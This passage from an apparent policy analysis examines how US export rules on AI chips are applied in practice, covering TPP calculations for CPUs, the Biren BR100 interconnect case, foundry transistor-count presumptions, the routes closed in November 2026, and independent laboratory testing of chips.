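Requiring the theoretical maximum stops a designer from using a typical or measured speed, which would nearly always be lower. The rule on claims gives outsiders something to check, since a company can't easily advertise one speed to customers and report a lower one to BIS.

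The two figures may differ. Suppose a brochure gives 590 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 4,720, but the circuits could perform 620 trillion at their highest clock speed, for a TPP of 4,960. The chip should still count as above the 4,800 threshold, because the notes also call for the theoretical maximum. But a foundry or exporter with only the brochure would not know about the higher figure.

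"Theoretically possible" also needs a limit, because many chips can run faster than their rated speed with more voltage and better cooling, and the notes as CSET quotes them don't specify a clock speed. This matters little for most AI chips, because the manufacturer publishes an operation rate, but it matters more for chips without a published rate.

### Processors with no published rate

CPUs increasingly include circuits for AI arithmetic, but their manufacturers rarely publish an operation rate. In its analysis of more than 900 AI chip products, CSET had to calculate the rate for most CPUs itself:

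operations per second = operations per core per cycle × number of cores × cycles per second.

Each input can be uncertain. Some of Intel's server CPUs have two vector units per core and others have one, so an examiner has to check the exact model. A CPU has a base clock speed, which it can sustain under heavy work, and one or more higher "boost" speeds. CSET used the boost speed for all cores running together when it could find that figure, and the base speed otherwise. It notes that BIS has not said which speed is correct.

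Whether a CPU is controlled can depend on this choice. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each capable of 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. Its two dies total about 1,526 square millimetres.

| Clock speed | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Result for a data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.9 GHz | 249 | 1,990 | 1.3 | Outside 3A090 |
| All-core boost, 2.9 GHz | 380 | 3,040 | 2.0 | Under 3A090.b |

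Two careful exporters could therefore classify the same product differently. The boost speed seems closer to a theoretical maximum, but a CPU may not be able to sustain it when all its AI circuits are in use.

CSET's calculations suggested that 13 of Intel's Xeon CPUs fell under the lower tier of the controls. Three Tachyum CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip appeared to need a full licence for China. CSET could not calculate performance density for some products because it could not find their die area.

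A manufacturer might respond by disabling a CPU's AI circuits for restricted markets, which would mean also checking whether a buyer could re-enable them. CSET cites Intel's 2021 Alder Lake processors as a precedent. Intel first turned off a set of vector instructions through microcode, which is low-level software, and later disabled them physically. A laboratory would find the instructions missing in both versions, but it would need the physical change to be sure that a buyer couldn't restore them.

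Manufacturers could easily supply the missing figures. AMD (2026) already publishes adjusted peak performance, the older rating that export rules still use for computers, for its EPYC server processors, although it warns that the figures may change without notice. BIS could specify a clock speed and ask manufacturers to publish TPP in the same way.

### Biren's eighth link

The Chinese start-up Biren designed an AI processor called the BR100, and the chip's published specification changed in October 2022 while the Taiwanese foundry TSMC was manufacturing it. By Biren's own figures, the BR100 had an operation count of about 16,400, far above the threshold of 4,800. Under the rule then in force, its status depended on whether its interconnect bandwidth also reached 600 gigabytes per second.

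SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* reports that, after the rule appeared, Biren changed its website to show the BR100 with seven links to other processors instead of eight. Each link carried 64 gigabytes per second and a further connection carried 128, so the change lowered the listed total from 640 gigabytes per second to 576.

TSMC then stopped production, although Biren had concluded that its chips did not meet the American threshold. Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022), citing one unnamed source, says that TSMC had not decided whether the chips met the threshold, but acted because public information suggested that Biren's products were faster than Nvidia's A100, which the rule covered.

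SemiAnalysis argues that the US government would have had no way to verify that the eighth link was disabled. That overstates the problem for a finished chip, because a laboratory could test each link by connecting a device to it. But a foundry would have had difficulty verifying this, because unless Biren had changed the design, the dies leaving the factory would have had eight links regardless of the specifications on the website, and somebody would have disabled one later.

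The rule's wording made the answer even less certain. The BR100 contains two dies that exchange data at 896 gigabytes per second, and SemiAnalysis notes that the rule did not specify whether the limit applied to a die or a whole package. A smaller product, the BR104, used one die with the die-to-die connection switched off. It was above the limit if inactive circuits counted, but otherwise its bandwidth was only 384 gigabytes per second. SemiAnalysis also thought a Chinese packager could take BR104s apart and build BR100s from the dies.

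The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never had to settle these points. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the 2022 wording with simpler paragraphs that do not depend on interconnect. BIS also added Biren to the Entity List in October 2023, so TSMC could no longer supply it without a licence, whatever the chips' bandwidth.

### Estimating transistors when performance is unknown

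From 2023, BIS told foundries to investigate a design with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, a combination it called a "red flag". A foundry that could not resolve its doubts was supposed to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. BIS later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the 3A090 limits, and the red flag did not cover those chips. CSET adds that the red flag was a weak test for CPUs, because very few of them use HBM.

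The January 2025 rule reversed the burden. When a foundry or packager wants to export a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS has either approved the company that designed the chip or treats it as "authorized". According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, this designer must also supply a datasheet or other statement that the chip's TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a.
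- **The foundry's own count.** The foundry packages the chip outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and states that the final package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **An approved packager's count.** A packager on BIS's list makes the same statement.

For packages without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation includes no separate figure for 2028.

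The estimated transistor count of a die is its area multiplied by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million, a die of 250 square millimetres has an estimated 25 billion transistors, which is below the limit, but a package with two such dies has an estimated 50 billion, which is above it. Because the total depends on how many dies are in the package, the statement has to come from the company that packages the chip.

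The estimate is easy to repeat, but it predicts performance only roughly. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. A chip with a quarter of its area and a quarter of its arithmetic units would have about 20 billion, well below the limit. Its TPP would be about 3,950 and its performance density would be 19.4, the same as the H100's. A data-centre version would therefore fall under 3A090.a, but the foundry would no longer have to presume that it did. BIS says that a chip below the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, which is right for anything as large as an H100 but less so for smaller designs.

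The estimate also catches large chips designed for other purposes, such as Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor with 92 billion transistors. Apple avoids the presumption because it is one of the 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, that BIS approved in the original rule.

For these companies, the check relies on the designer's own figures, with the safeguard that BIS has looked into the designer's ownership, customers and record of compliance. For authorized designers, which BIS has not vetted in the same way, the foundry must send a quarterly report naming each product and the quantity sold. The foundry must also complete a questionnaire covering, for example, whether the customer seems to be overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination.

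### The routes that closed in November 2026

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the interim rule that restricted remote access to chips also left designers with fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they are in places where advanced AI chips require a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of the designer's ultimate parent company matters too.

이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, published in South Korea's Electronic Times, that a foundry or packager can no longer rely on a transistor count if the designer or its parent is in certain countries. These are China, Russia and the other countries in the groups already subject to the licence requirement, plus the five countries that BIS added in November. In these cases, only the route for approved and authorized designers remains.

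Suppose a start-up in Malaysia designs a security-camera chip with 5 billion transistors. Before 19 November, a South Korean foundry could have made and packaged the chip, confirmed that it had far fewer than 30 billion transistors, and sent it to Malaysia without a licence. Now the foundry must presume that the chip is a data-centre AI processor unless the designer has the right status.

이 says the new rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia, dividing an AI processor into dies below the transistor limit, and ordering them from foundries in South Korea or Taiwan. The quarter-size H100 shows that this scheme could work. But the rule makes the decision depend on the designer instead of using a better measure of the chip, so small companies with harmless products now face delays because of where they are based. 이 reports that small and medium-sized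 designers were the main users of the routes that closed.

The remaining route is also about to narrow. To be authorized, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries. Until 31 December 2026, any designer that meets the conditions qualifies. After that, it must also have applied for full approval, and its status lasts only 180 days from when it applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved this date from 13 April in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), partly to give itself more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers.

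### Independent laboratories

BIS requires physical testing in only one of the procedures described here, the case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau that it introduced in January 2026. Chips under that review are already on sale in the United States, so a laboratory can test the finished product.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and be free of control by any company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The laboratory may not own a stake in the exporter, the customer or any other party to the transaction, or gain anything from the export except its fee. The fee still leaves some conflict of interest, since the exporter chooses the laboratory. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access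 to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

The laboratory has to confirm that the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package DRAM capacity are no higher than the figures in the licence application. If an exporter declares a TPP of 15,800 and the laboratory finds 16,500, the chip fails, even though it is well below the legal limit of 21,000.

The laboratory may test a representative sample from each batch, but the rule sets no sample size. If a fraction p of the chips in a large batch differ from their description, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

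1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of the chips are different, a sample of 20 has a 64 percent chance of including one, and a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance. If only 1 percent are different, the laboratory would need about 300 chips to reach 95 percent. Sampling is therefore a good defence against an exporter who swaps many of the chips for faster ones, but it would not reveal a hidden setting that every chip shares, because all the samples would give the same misleading result.

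The rule also prescribes no test method, and TPP is hard to confirm by measurement. A laboratory can time a large matrix multiplication, but timed results nearly always fall below the theoretical peak, so a low result would not confirm the declared figure. To confirm that TPP is "at or below" a figure, the laboratory has to establish how many arithmetic units are active, how much each does per cycle, and how fast the clock can run. It will probably need the manufacturer's documents to do this.

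Exporters must give BIS the laboratory's name and its certificate, but the rule doesn't require BIS to publish either. Unless BIS publishes them, other manufacturers and researchers can't compare the laboratories' methods or learn how closely their results agree.

### What a laboratory needs for each metric

| Metric | Documents and equipment | Earliest useful check | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
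| TPP | Number of active arithmetic units, operations per cycle, top clock speed | Design | Exact, if everybody uses the same clock speed |
| Performance density | The same, plus die area and manufacturing process | Order with a foundry | Same as TPP |
| DRAM capacity | Memory part numbers, short test program | Packaging | Exact |
| DRAM bandwidth | Memory part numbers, short test program | Packaging for the peak, first samples for a timed test | Usually within a few percent |
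| SRAM bandwidth | Internal design documents, program written for the chip | Design for the peak, first samples for a timed test | Poor until a rule says where to measure |
| Interconnect bandwidth | List of every port, second device or test board | First samples | Usually within a few percent for active links |
| Delivered throughput | Complete server, reference model, tuned software | First samples, but better after months of tuning | Good with identical software, poor without it |
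| Energy per inference | The same, plus an external power meter | Same as delivered throughput | Also depends on power settings and which parts the meter covers |

The laboratory can measure the die area needed for performance density after removing the package's lid or cooling plate. Checking whether the transistors are planar is harder without the foundry's records, because it requires cutting through the die and examining it under an electron microscope. The January rule does not list die area among the quantities to confirm, which makes sense because its limits do not use performance density.

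The DRAM measurements are the most practical for routine testing, because one short program can run on many samples in a day.

Testing interconnect takes more preparation. The January definition adds up all of a chip's inputs and outputs, including its ordinary connection to the host computer, so the laboratory must first find every port. The laboratory may also need a proprietary switch or a second processor to run the links at full speed. As with Biren, a link that doesn't respond may be permanently disabled or only switched off.

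An analog chip would need a different kind of test, whether the rule used TPP or the measure of information that Hawkins and Vuduc propose. The laboratory would have to run known inputs through the chip many times and record how far the outputs differ from the correct answers. Circuit noise changes with temperature, so two laboratories would need to agree on the temperature as well as the inputs. Design documents could give an earlier estimate, but the chip's actual accuracy would be unknown until the first samples arrived.

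Tests of delivered throughput and energy require the most from a laboratory, which needs both the hardware and engineers who can tune software for an unfamiliar chip. The same hardware could be used to test a chip against a model-capability threshold based on running a model, but no laboratory could test a single chip against a threshold based on training a model.

A regulator who wanted foundries to use a timed test could let them make a few hundred samples but not start volume production until a laboratory had tested them. The designer's order would be on hold during the tests. The chip's software would still be at an early stage, so a low score would be a poor reason to release the order, and the foundry would still need a limit based on the chip's specifications.
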